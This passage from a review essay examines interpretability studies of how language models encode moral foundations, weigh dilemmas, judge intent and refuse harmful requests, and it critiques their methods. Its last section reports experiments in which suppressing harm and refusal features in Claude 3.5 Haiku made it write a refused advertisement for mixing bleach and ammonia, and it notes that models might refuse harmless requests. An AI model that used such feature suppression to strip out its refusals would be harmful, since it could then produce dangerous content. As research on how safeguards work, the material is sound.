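Yu and colleagues started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes in which somebody violates one moral foundation. In one Care scene, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway. They had a language model write more scenes in the same style, bringing the total to just over 200 for each foundation. 39 people rated the new scenes about as wrong as the originals. In a control set of similar size, people break mere conventions. At each layer, a foundation's direction is the difference between the mean activations for its scenes and for the control scenes.

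A direction built from tidy vignettes might work only on tidy vignettes, so they tested theirs on Reddit posts. They projected each post's activation onto a foundation's direction and compared two groups of scores, one from posts that people had labelled with that foundation and one from a non-moral baseline. Their measure of the gap was

standardised distance = W / σ

where W is the smallest average shift that would turn one group's scores into the other's, and σ is the typical spread within a group. Seven of the 14 models are base models, which have had pretraining only, so five foundations give 35 combinations. In all 35, the labelled posts scored higher than the baseline at the layer the researchers selected, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71.

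These gaps are mostly small. Another measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random labelled post scores higher along a foundation's direction than a random baseline post, where 0.5 is chance. Yu and colleagues report that every combination exceeded 0.55. The median base model reached 0.61 for Authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.56 for Loyalty, the worst.

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because for each combination the researchers used the layer with the largest gap and considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, the labelled posts scored lower in a third of all layer and foundation pairs. But a low score on Reddit may mean that the vignettes produced a poor direction, rather than that the model represents the foundation poorly. A probe trained on the posts themselves might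 do much better.

### What pretraining and post-training contribute

The base models already separate the posts, though only weakly, so the distinction cannot come from post-training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how early it appears. The research institute Ai2 has published 37 snapshots of its small model OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 steps of pretraining. At each snapshot, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each moral foundation (the usual five plus Liberty). Each probe was trained to tell sentences about its foundation from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic.

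Before training, the probes were right 51 percent of the time, which is chance. They reached 73 percent after 1,000 steps and 97 percent after 5,000. The arrangement of the six directions settled over the same period and then changed only slowly. The test sets were small, with eight pairs of sentences for each foundation, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend. The model came to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones very early in training, though nobody had trained it to be an assistant or shown it a list of values.

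Post-training changes the separation differently across developers. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its post-trained version at the layer where the base model had done best. The distance for Care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the distance for Sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, all five distances fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The distances barely changed in the larger Llama model, but post-training made the directions more consistent in both Llama models. The share of layers with the wrong order fell from 33 to 4 percent in the smaller model and from 25 to 3 percent in the larger one.

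It is not known why Llama and Qwen moved in opposite directions. Their developers used different data and training recipes, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### How distinct the foundations are

A model could pass all the tests so far with one general detector for moral content, which would respond to cruelty and treason alike. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between the six directions. For two directions of length one, the cosine of the angle is their product,

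cos(v, w) = v · w

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A single moral detector would give values near 1, and six unrelated detectors would give values near 0. The average in the middle layers of the fully trained model was about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of 75 degrees.

The foundations are therefore largely separate but not independent. Reblitz-Richardson built six directions in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, and the average cosine between them was only 0.013. The moral directions share something that these do not, which may be moral content or emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a control set of emotional but non-moral sentences would distinguish between the two explanations, but leaves this test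 for later.

The paper also calls the foundations "frameworks", a word it uses only as a synonym, according to a footnote. Readers could take the word to mean ethical theories, but the paper did not test whether models distinguish utilitarianism from Kantian ethics.

Yu and colleagues likewise describe the foundations as distinct, but their comparisons between pairs of foundations only partly support this. Loyalty and Authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with standardised distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of the 14, although the theory groups Fairness with Care. The models seem to have three clusters: Care, Sanctity, and a group containing Fairness, Loyalty and Authority. This is still evidence against a single scale of harm, but it supports the five-part theory less strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

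The two studies partly agree on which moral concepts are encoded close together. Loyalty and Authority are again the closest pair in the middle layer that Reblitz-Richardson examines in most detail. But Sanctity stands apart in 12 of Yu and colleagues' models, whereas Reblitz-Richardson finds it grouped with Care in 10 of 16 layers.

Differences like this may come from the texts as much as from the models. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in a larger OLMo model from 30 of the original vignettes and compared them with the directions from the first set of sentences. The cosine between the two versions of the same foundation's direction ranged from 0.07 for Authority to 0.21 for Liberty. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine very close to zero, so the two versions are somewhat related. But the directions for different foundations in the first set had an average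 cosine of about 0.4 with each other, computed by the same method. Some of the mismatch is due to noise in the new directions, which use five vignettes per foundation. Still, speaking of "the Care direction" in a model is risky when a new set of examples produces a substantially different one.

### What the sparse features respond to

Yu and colleagues broke each foundation's direction into parts to find out what it contains. In four models with ready-made sparse autoencoders, they picked out the ten features closest to each direction in about every fourth layer. Judging by their labels, some of these features are plainly moral. One Care feature in Llama responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, and one in Qwen responds to condemnations of bullying.

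Many other features look like topics. The Care features in Qwen include one for healthy, low-calorie food. The Authority features in Llama include one for job titles such as "assistant professor", and the Fairness features include one for the quality of evidence in medical studies. A Sanctity feature in the base version of Llama responds to text about religious education for Christian children. The search produced no confident match for Loyalty, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of documents they searched.

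Writers connect care with health and authority with institutions, so it makes sense that a model would too. But a direction made of such features would also respond to a hospital leaflet that describes no wrongdoing. In the case of the dying relative, the direction could be active because the question mentions pain and death, even if the model doesn't represent how the lie would affect her.

### Shifting answers to a questionnaire

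Yu and colleagues also steered all 14 models along their directions and measured the effect with a standard moral questionnaire, on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Rather than have the model write an answer, they took the probability p it assigned to each rating and computed the average:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

The researchers steered the models in both directions, with pushes of up to 20 percent of the typical length of an activation. At that strength, scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering did little damage to other abilities. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score rose and fell almost in proportion to the push.

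The result of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers steered at every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those where the response was close to a straight line. It means that nearly every combination had at least one layer with a nearly straight, rising response. A small change to a model's activations in almost any direction will change its output roughly in proportion to the size of the change, and with dozens of layers to choose from, some will change the output as intended. The paper doesn't report steering with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the moral content of the direction.

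The effects were also modest. Post-trained Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push moved its score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version had a slope of 0.41, and its score moved by about 0.08 points. Post-training made the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral models easier to steer and the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that post-training sharpened the directions in some model families and blurred them in others.

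The researchers also steered along the sum of the ten sparse features for each foundation, which had a larger effect than the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations. The two results are not fully independent, because the features were chosen for their closeness to that direction. The two methods also used different layers, and in one of the four models, steering with the features did more damage to general knowledge, a loss of about 3.4 points. Still, the result suggests that ten features are enough to produce the shift.

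A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of values, gives better evidence that the directions carry moral content. Pushing a model from Authority towards Care should raise its scores for values such as benevolence and lower them for values such as conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 76 percent of 84 comparisons; about half would by chance. The results varied widely between models. Every prediction, including one about political views, held in four models, but none held in the base version of Mistral.

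Rating a general statement about compassion is also a different task from judging a case, so these shifts may not carry over to verdicts. Yu and colleagues did not remove a direction to test whether a model's ordinary answers depend on it.

### The case for moral indifference

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They examined 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and argue that their activations barely reflect the difference between virtue and vice, or between minor and grave wrongs.

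Their standard of comparison is a set of about 250,000 judgments of everyday actions. Each action has a rating from −2 (very immoral) to 2 (very moral) and an estimate from 0 to 4 of how many people would agree. They combine the two:

severity = (size of rating / 2) × (agreement / 4)

One worker gave a rating of −1 and an agreement of 3 to an action that makes other people lose trust in you. Its severity as a betrayal is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375.

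Li and colleagues then ran four tests. They averaged the activations for the clearest examples of each virtue and, separately, of its opposing vice. In the middle layers of most models, the two averages pointed in similar directions, often with a cosine above 0.5. The correlation between an action's severity and its closeness to the typical example stayed below 0.55. When an algorithm grouped the activations without labels, the groups hardly matched the five foundations. Finally, probes trained to predict the severity scores explained at most 26 percent of the variation in those scores. Larger models and post-trained ones did no better.

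All of this is consistent with the evidence that models represent moral foundations, because activations can contain a distinction without it being their most prominent feature. Suppose activations have two entries, the first for how much a text is about caring and harming, and the second for whether the act is kind or cruel. If kind acts average (3, 1) and cruel acts average (3, −1), the cosine between these averages is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which Li and colleagues would take as a sign of indifference. But a probe that reads the second entry could perfectly distinguish kind acts from cruel ones.

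The same goes for the grouping test. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on the larger OLMo model and also found almost no match with the foundations, with a score of 0.032 out of a possible 1. Yet probes on the same model distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones with near-perfect accuracy. Grouping algorithms pick up the biggest differences between texts, and a text's setting, such as a wedding or a workplace, probably makes a bigger difference than the foundation it involves.

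The studies also test different abilities. Yu and colleagues test whether a model can tell that a post concerns Care at all, and since their vignettes show only violations, a model could do well without separating kindness from cruelty. Li and colleagues test for that separation and for degrees of severity. A model might well recognise that a question is about harm but encode the amount of harm only roughly, which would greatly affect its verdicts.

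It is hard to tell from these tests how rough the encoding is. Li and colleagues deliberately kept only actions that a single worker had judged, so each severity score is that worker's opinion multiplied by the same worker's guess about everyone else's. They do not report how well one worker's scores would predict another's, so a correlation of 0.55 could be poor or close to the best possible. In the last layers, their probes did so much worse than guessing the average that they were probably fitted badly. If the model had only discarded the information, the probes would have scored near zero.

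The one real disagreement is about the effect of post-training. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, and only Yu and colleagues saw a marked change. This may be because Li and colleagues mainly averaged activations over a whole sentence, while Yu and colleagues used the last token. When Li and colleagues tried the last token, the difference between virtue and vice reappeared sharply in the final layers. Their sentences all end in "is morally", so at the last token the model has to predict a word such as "wrong". Post-training may mostly affect that final stage, though neither study tested this.

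### Repairing the representation

Li and colleagues went on to alter one model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether better moral representations would improve its answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the moral judgments, picked out the features that correlated with a single foundation, and retrained only those. The retraining rewarded features for responding more strongly to graver acts and for keeping virtue and vice apart. While the model ran, they nudged its activation h a tenth of the way towards the autoencoder's version of it, ĥ:

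h' = h + 0.1 × (ĥ − h)

They tested the steered model on 1,000 Chinese prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with Gemini-2.5-Flash, another language model, as the judge. Intervening at layer 11 gave the best result at this strength: the steered model won 75.4 percent of direct comparisons with the unaltered model and lost 17.6 percent. The number of perfect safety scores rose from 908 to as many as 953, depending on the layer. The autoencoder had learned from English judgments, so the improvement carried over to another language.

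Li and colleagues compared the steered model only with the unmodified one, which is not enough to support their conclusion that the model's weak answers came from moral indifference. An autoencoder trained entirely on moral scenarios will pull any activation towards those scenarios, and this alone could make answers more cautious and sympathetic. Repeating the experiment with the same autoencoder as it was before its moral features were retrained would show whether the retraining had any effect.

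The 75 percent figure is doubtful for another reason. When the researchers intervened at layer 33, the number of perfect safety scores fell from 908 to 848 and the number of perfect scores for emotional nuance fell from 867 to 777, yet in direct comparisons the same judge still preferred the steered model by 635 to 277. The judging prompt counts a win when the second answer is better, so the steered answer seems always to have come second. A language model acting as judge may favour one position, and swapping the order would have been an easy way to check for this.

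### When two foundations conflict

The deathbed lie is hard because it involves more than one concern, while most of these tests use texts that involve only one. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 300 short dilemmas, with a language model's help, that set one foundation against another. In one that sets Care against Authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, a probe learned a direction that separates the dilemmas from neutral texts. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of that direction consists of the two foundations' own directions, with a score of 1 meaning that it would consist entirely of them.

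The average was 0.118 at the best layer, compared with 0.044 for foundations that were not part of the dilemma. Both concerns are therefore present in nearly equal shares, but together they account for only about 12 percent of the direction. According to the paper's abstract, most of the remainder represents the conflict itself. According to its results section, at least some of the remainder may reflect a difference in style, because the dilemmas are short stories and the single-foundation texts are plain statements. Even if a model represents the patient's agony and the hospital's rules equally, that balance does not show which one will determine its answer.

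## How a verdict on a dilemma is reached

A model that recommends a nurse break protocol to spare a patient agony must somehow give more weight to the patient's suffering than to the protocol. Probes can show that both concerns are present in the model's activations. To find out which one decides the answer, researchers have to trace both to the final choice, which is easiest in a model whose only output is a choice.

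### A transformer that only answers trolley problems

The best-known dilemma in this research is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online experiment based on this problem, made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer on more than three million of these choices. The model has about 104,000 parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama-3.1-8B.

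This model receives each dilemma as 46 tokens instead of text, with one token for each of 23 types of character (man, girl, doctor, criminal, cat) on each side of the choice. Of the 64 numbers in a token, 32 encode the type of character, 16 encode how many there are, and 16 encode which side they are on. One extra token gathers information from the others over two layers, and a small network turns the result into the probability of choosing one outcome over the other. The researchers run every dilemma twice, swapping the sides the second time, and average the two answers so that the order of the sides cannot affect the verdict.

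The model matched 77 percent of human choices on dilemmas it had not seen in training. This result is hard to judge because the paper gives no baseline, and because people answer the same dilemma differently, so no model could reach 100 percent.

Goel and colleagues used 20,000 artificial dilemmas to estimate how much each character's presence changes the model's choice, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raises the probability that the model favours her side by 12 percentage points, a pushchair by 11 and a girl by 9. A criminal lowers it by 10, a homeless person by 4, an old woman by 6 and a cat by slightly less than 6.

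The researchers also gave each character a weight w, which they read off from the model's choices in head-to-head comparisons, with a man fixed at 1. They then scored real dilemmas like this:

score = sum of (number × w) on the left − sum of (number × w) on the right

Suppose a man has a weight of 1 and a criminal has a weight of 0.5. Three men on the left against four criminals on the right would score 3 − 2 = 1, so the men's side would win. On 350,000 test dilemmas, the model's choice agreed with the score 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for always giving the more common answer. A weighted head count therefore reproduces most of this model's choices. A large model's verdicts would probably be harder to summarize this compactly.

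The head count was hard to find inside the network, even at this size. The researchers trained a mask to pick out neurons that carry the score, and it selected 45 of the 256 in the second layer's MLP. A simple classifier using only the output of those neurons could tell which side scored higher about 95 percent of the time. Yet switching them off reduced the model's agreement with the score by only 1.2 percentage points, about 8 percent of its lead over always giving the more common answer. Switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons do contribute, but the model mostly reaches its choice without them.

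The paper's evidence for its claims about layers is weaker. Goel and colleagues locate the bias against criminals in the first layer and the preference for humans over animals in the second. They score each attention head by multiplying how much its weights vary by how closely those weights track the bias, but they did not alter any heads to check the result. They suggest that developers could remove the bias against criminals by intervening on a single head, which is plausible but untested.

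I doubt that much of this would carry over to a chat model, where even listing the inputs is a problem.

 

The designers decided in advance that a moral choice depends on who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on, so the model could hardly have used anything else. Its input can't represent a promise, a motive or a wish to hear the truth, so it can't be tested on lying to the dying relative. A chat model has to extract such facts from prose, using neurons that also process recipes and football reports. If a two-layer network can nearly do without the neurons that carry the answer, backup routes are probably at least as common in a network with dozens of layers. Goel and colleagues write that moral competence does not require a large pretrained model, but in the roadmap's terms they have shown moderate performance on a survey rather than competence.

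### Judging what someone intended

Blame usually depends on what a person meant to do, a factor the Moral Machine leaves out. People judge a side effect as more intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person who caused it foresaw it and did not care either way. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake or part of what "intentional" ordinarily means.

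Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in three families of open models. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one of them, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model then rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The researchers collected 283 ratings per scenario, varying the randomness of the sampling slightly, and computed

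gap = mean rating for harmful side effects − mean rating for helpful ones

They did this for each base model and its fine-tuned (post-trained) version. They also measured the gap after replacing some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, and the last column gives the smallest gap they obtained this way.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with base activations at one layer |
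|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and the gap in their ratings was 3.15. Fine-tuning also produced a gap in models with one and two billion parameters, and in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma the gap reached 6.07, nearly double the human figure.

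The small gaps in the base models are puzzling because those models learned from text written by people. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is latent after pretraining and that fine-tuning makes it visible by rewarding consistent evaluations. Another possibility is that the base models' ratings barely depended on the question. If a model picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 scenarios would typically vary by about 0.5 from run to run. The three base models' averages varied by about 0.6. This comparison is rough, but near-random ratings would show almost no gap, regardless of what the model represents about Bill.

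To locate the effect, the researchers first compared the average activations on harmful and helpful scenarios at each layer. In the fine-tuned models, the differences were concentrated in the middle and later layers, while the base models showed little difference anywhere. The researchers then patched activations by running a scenario through the base model, copying its residual stream at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every layer, and in each model at least one patch nearly closed the gap.

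The patching results do not quite support Raimondi and colleagues' conclusion that the bias is in a small set of mid-to-late layers. The residual stream at any layer contains the results of all the layers below it, so the patched model is in effect the base model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model above it. In Llama, a patch at layer 11 of 32 was enough to make the gap small. The upper two thirds of the fine-tuned network therefore produce little of the effect when they start from the base model's activations. Fine-tuning must have changed something in the lower layers that the effect depends on, even if the differences in activations only become large later.

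The patch also seems to remove more than the Knobe effect. The researchers report that it reduced the models' general abilities by around 1 percent, which is about right as an average over four benchmarks, but some individual scores changed much more. Mistral lost 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and gained 5.9 on a general-knowledge test. On three of the four benchmarks, its patched score was closer to the base model's than to the fine-tuned model's. The patch seems to have turned Mistral partly back into a base model, removing the gap along with other effects of fine-tuning. It would help to see the patched models' ratings as well as the gap between them, because a model that answers 5 to everything also has a gap of zero.

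This is a noising experiment in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense. It supports the claim that something fine-tuning changed is necessary for the effect in the fine-tuned model. Copying activations the other way, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, would test whether those changes are also sufficient.

### Weighing outcomes against duties

Two people can agree about what someone intended and still disagree about whether the act was wrong. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would consider the pain the deathbed lie spares. A deontologist, who thinks some duties hold even when breaking them would do more good, might still object to the lie. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) looked inside language models for the places where these two ways of reasoning diverge.

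Yuan and colleagues trace the pathways associated with each framework and search for branch points, where the pathways converge and then diverge. At a branch point, they gate the unwanted branch, stopping its signal from reaching later parts of the model without changing anything upstream. If the target is utilitarian reasoning, they gate the branch that leads away from it. They report that gating alone makes the model reason more in the target framework.

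For finer control, they add a form of steering. At each branch-point layer, they find a pair of directions that distinguish utilitarian from deontological reasoning, using a technique called Common Spatial Patterns. It comes from the analysis of brain recordings and looks for directions along which one class of data varies a lot and the other varies little. A user then sets how much weight each framework should get, and the method makes the smallest change to the residual stream that brings its projections onto the two directions into line with those weights. In the simplest case, where the directions v₁ and v₂ have length one and are at right angles, and the desired projections are t₁ and t₂, such a change looks like this:

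h' = h + (t₁ − v₁ · h)v₁ + (t₂ − v₂ · h)v₂

If an activation is h = (1, 3, 5), v₁ and v₂ point along its first two entries, and both targets are 2, the new activation is (2, 2, 5). The third entry, which might encode who is dying or what language the question is in, stays the same, so a minimal change should do little damage to other abilities. Yuan and colleagues report that, on real-life dilemmas, the method reliably achieves the requested balance, largely preserves general capabilities and outperforms other recent methods.

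The gating result suggests that a model may represent the facts of a case, such as the deathbed lie, once and then evaluate them along partly separate routes. Researchers can push a model towards one framework at a branch point, but an unaltered model might reach its verdict elsewhere. Better evidence would be that activity at the branch points on ordinary runs predicts which framework the answer will follow. A model may also reason in utilitarian terms without reaching its verdict for utilitarian reasons, since the text may not reflect what produced the choice.

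Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance*, avoided the written reasoning and measured the verdict directly. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct unfinished sentences in pairs, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally", and compared the logits for possible next words:

margin = logit of permissive words − logit of restrictive words

Permissive words include "acceptable" and "justified", and restrictive ones include "wrong". Subtracting the last-token activations of one sentence in a pair from those of the other gives a direction for that pair. The researchers added this direction at ten layers at once and checked whether the margin moved as expected. A shift counted as a success only if it exceeded 0.078, a threshold chosen so that 95 percent of the shifts on neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is", fell below it. At the strongest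 setting, 1.2, steering succeeded on 57 of 284 pairs, or 20.1 percent.

That figure probably overstates the effect. At a strength of 1.0, only 10 pairs (3.5 percent) passed, which is no better than chance, since 5 percent of neutral shifts exceed the threshold by construction. Liga and Yu calibrated the threshold on strengths no greater than 1.0, so a strength of 1.2 might have pushed many neutral prompts past it too. The 284 pairs are also largely rewordings of a smaller set of contrasts, and a pair can pass because the margin moved even if the verdict stayed the same. Changing a liar's motive in the prompt can reverse the expected verdict, but adding the corresponding difference to these activations usually had little measurable effect.

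### Which neurons are active on a trolley problem

Interventions like these begin with a guess about where to intervene. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead catalogued which neurons are active while the model deals with moral questions. They changed nothing inside the model, so their results cannot show which of these neurons produce its answers.

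The 54 prompts consist of 17 on dilemmas, public policy and ethics itself, 6 role-plays, and 31 versions of the trolley problem. In 15 of the trolley versions, the way of intervening varies, from pulling a lever to bribing a bystander or giving a military order. In the other 16, the people on the tracks vary. One version has five people of the user's own faith on one track and one person of a different faith on the other, and another has five convicted criminals on one track and a law-abiding citizen on the other.

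A tool from the research organisation Transluce lists the neurons that are unusually active on each prompt and gives a language model's description of each one. Dasdan and colleagues labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a list that includes "moral", "harm", "duty" and "safety". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in another sense. On average, between 5.1 and 5.7 percent of the neurons they analysed were ethics-related in every group of prompts. The researchers ran no comparable non-moral prompts, so it is unclear whether the percentage would be any lower for those.

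Ethics-labelled neurons ranked higher in the trolley prompts than in the other prompts. The tool scores a neuron by comparing its activation with the extreme values it reaches on other text. The highest-scoring ethics-labelled neuron had a median rank of 3 in the trolley prompts and 9 in the others. About a fifth of the top ten neurons in the trolley prompts had an ethics label, roughly four times the overall share.

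A single neuron accounts for much of this. Neuron 3837 in layer 16, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people, is in the top ten for every trolley prompt. If it is not counted as an ethics neuron, the median rank drops from 3 to 6 in the prompts that vary the method and to 7 in those that vary the people. The ethics-labelled share of the top ten is then only about twice the overall share. A neuron with that description may mostly recognise a famous puzzle rather than compare the lives at stake.

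The ranks are also noisy. Two of the prompts differ only in spacing, yet the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron came fourth on one and second on the other, and the two prompts shared only six of their top ten neurons. The tool's analysis also covers the model's reply as well as the question, so a neuron can rank highly because the model has started writing about utilitarianism.

Of the 31 trolley answers, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 made no definite recommendation. Stated confidence averaged 8.3 out of 10 when the method varied and 7.8 when the people did. The model answered each prompt only once, so chance could account for some of these differences. The answers and the neuron lists also come from separate runs, so the lists don't show which neurons were active when the model gave a particular verdict.

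### Frames and vocabulary traps

The same tool groups active neurons by topic. For the standard trolley prompt, the largest groups concern medicine and science, trains, mathematics, law and the Bible, and the largest group with an ethics title ranks eighth. A military group ranks first when the prompt involves a military order, and a sports group ranks first when it involves fans of rival teams. Dasdan and colleagues call this match between the setting and the leading topics situational anchoring, but it is far from universal. In the version with a software override, the programming group is small and ranks 72nd. Sports groups are among the ten largest for 8 of the 17 general prompts, including some unrelated to sport.

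They develop a hypothesis from this pattern called frame-conditioned moral computation. The surface vocabulary of a prompt selects a family of features, such as medical, legal or religious ones, and the model generates its answer within that frame. If this is right, a question about the deathbed lie that mentions a diagnosis and a hospital ward might get an answer about patients' rights, while one that mentions a priest might get an answer about sin.

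That isn't necessarily a fault, because a ward and a priest may be relevant. Dasdan and colleagues use the term "vocabulary trap" only for cases where incidental wording activates features that change the verdict, or the substantive reasons for it, even though the morally relevant content is the same. One candidate is the phrase "tied up" in the trolley prompt, since a group of neurons for physical restraint and bondage is active when the phrase appears. To test it, researchers would remove the phrase from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, then see whether altering those neurons has the same effect.

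Their data fit several other explanations equally well. Neurons for trains may rank highly just because the prompt contains words about trains, without selecting a frame or affecting the answer. The recommendations to intervene may come from comparing five with one, which would work the same way in any setting. Training may have made the model cautious about choosing between named groups, which would explain the lower confidence and the missing recommendations when the people vary. Or the topic features may be part of the moral reasoning itself, much as a doctor making a good triage decision thinks mostly about medicine. This last explanation deserves the most serious consideration, since a model could hardly work out what diverting the trolley would do without representing trains and fatal injuries.

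Dasdan and colleagues also conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people, rather than moral vocabulary, makes ethics-labelled neurons rank highly. When they asked the model to rank the five moral foundations, the highest-ranked ethics-labelled neuron came 78th, despite the prompt's moral vocabulary. The highest-ranked one came third for the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. But it came 37th for a surgeon deciding whether to implant false memories in a terminally ill child, and second for an abstract question about America's role in the world. Given these exceptions, the conjecture needs testing with matched prompts that vary harm and vocabulary separately.

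The paper's first version, from June 2026, made stronger claims. The researchers presented frame conditioning as the single mechanism behind their findings, and wrote that the trolley comparison confirmed that the model attends to whichever surface feature varies. They described neuron 3837 as stable across sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's output is. Based on written answers from Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, they also speculated that post-training rearranges what a model writes but leaves its underlying frames in place.

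In the October revision, the researchers treat frame conditioning as one hypothesis among several, say the temperature data don't support any claim about stability, and make no claim about frontier models. They also changed their account of the verdicts. In the June summary, they stated that varying people's identities made the model less confident but did not change its utilitarian conclusion. When they coded the answers under a fixed rule, more than a third of the trolley answers contained no definite recommendation.

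### Mechanistic alignment as a criterion

Dasdan and colleagues also propose a standard for future experiments to test. They call a model mechanistically aligned on some class of moral problems when the features that represent the ethically relevant facts cause its verdicts, and still do when researchers vary the surface framing. This standard combines two of the marks of moral agency set out earlier, that moral considerations cause the verdict and that irrelevant rewording does not change it.

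Under the revised criterion, a model could judge the deathbed lie entirely through features for illness, family and requests. The test is whether changing the feature for the woman's request to hear the truth changes the verdict, and whether it still does when the question is worded like a hospital form or a sermon. The features do not need to have moral-sounding descriptions, rank highly or sit together in one part of the model. In June, the researchers had instead asked whether ethics-related features are "computationally privileged", which made it look like a failing that most of the active neurons concerned trains and medicine.

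Testing this would require paraphrases that independent judges agree are morally equivalent, several runs of each, and comparable non-moral prompts as a baseline. Researchers would then alter the candidate features, record the complete answers, and use control interventions to check that they hadn't merely disrupted the model. People would also have to check the neuron descriptions, which the study took from Transluce mostly without verifying them.

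The criterion doesn't specify how much the relevant features must affect the verdict. In Goel and colleagues' small network, the 45 neurons that carried the score had a real but slight effect on the choice, and it is unclear whether that makes them responsible for it. The criterion also doesn't specify the direction of the effect, so a model that accurately represented the dying woman's distress and reliably recommended whatever would increase it would qualify. Anyone who uses the criterion will still have to check whether the model's verdicts are good.

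## How a request is recognised as harmful and refused

Refusals are the moral statements that users of AI assistants see most often. If a user asks for help tricking a dying relative into changing her will, the assistant might reply, "I can't help with that, because it would exploit someone vulnerable." This reply appears to combine a judgment that the plan is harmful with a decision not to help. If one computation produces both, then whenever the model refuses a request, it has represented that request as harmful. If separate computations produce them, the model could refuse a request it represents as harmless, or help with one it represents as harmful.

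### From a danger to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but mixing the two produces a toxic gas. Claude's refusals usually begin "I apologize", and the researchers worked backwards from the "I".

In the graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals. These activate features for harmful requests, which then activate features for refusing as the assistant. The refusal features make the model more likely to output "I". Features that respond to the human-and-assistant format also contribute. A side branch of the graph leads to features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit them. The researchers suspect that this inhibition comes from post-training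 that strongly favoured a stock apology.

They tested three parts of the graph on the real model. When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal and warning features weakened and the model wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because they had not suppressed the features on the words of its own reply. Suppressing the harmful-request features made the model write something closer to a public safety notice. Suppressing the features for the conversation format replaced the apology with an immediate warning.

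The safety notice is the most informative result because it shows that the model can represent a danger and respond to it without refusing. But all three tests removed something, so they are evidence only of necessity, and only on one prompt. Another prompt provides a little evidence of sufficiency, because activating a bomb-making feature also activated harmful-request features. That took ten times the strength the feature reached elsewhere in the same conversation. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar link in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The model normally answers a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, but the researchers found an "infectious disease" feature that triggers a refusal.

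Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features influence one another across prompts. Features for assassination, blackmail and criminals feed a general harmful-request feature. In graphs for 200 harmful requests, several dozen refusal features were consistently influential, and they fell loosely into several groups by meaning. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model many separate kinds of harm and fine-tuning then connects them to a general refusal. Their evidence is that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary can only learn features for what occurs in its text, and pretraining text contains few assistants refusing anything.

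### Separate directions for harm and refusal

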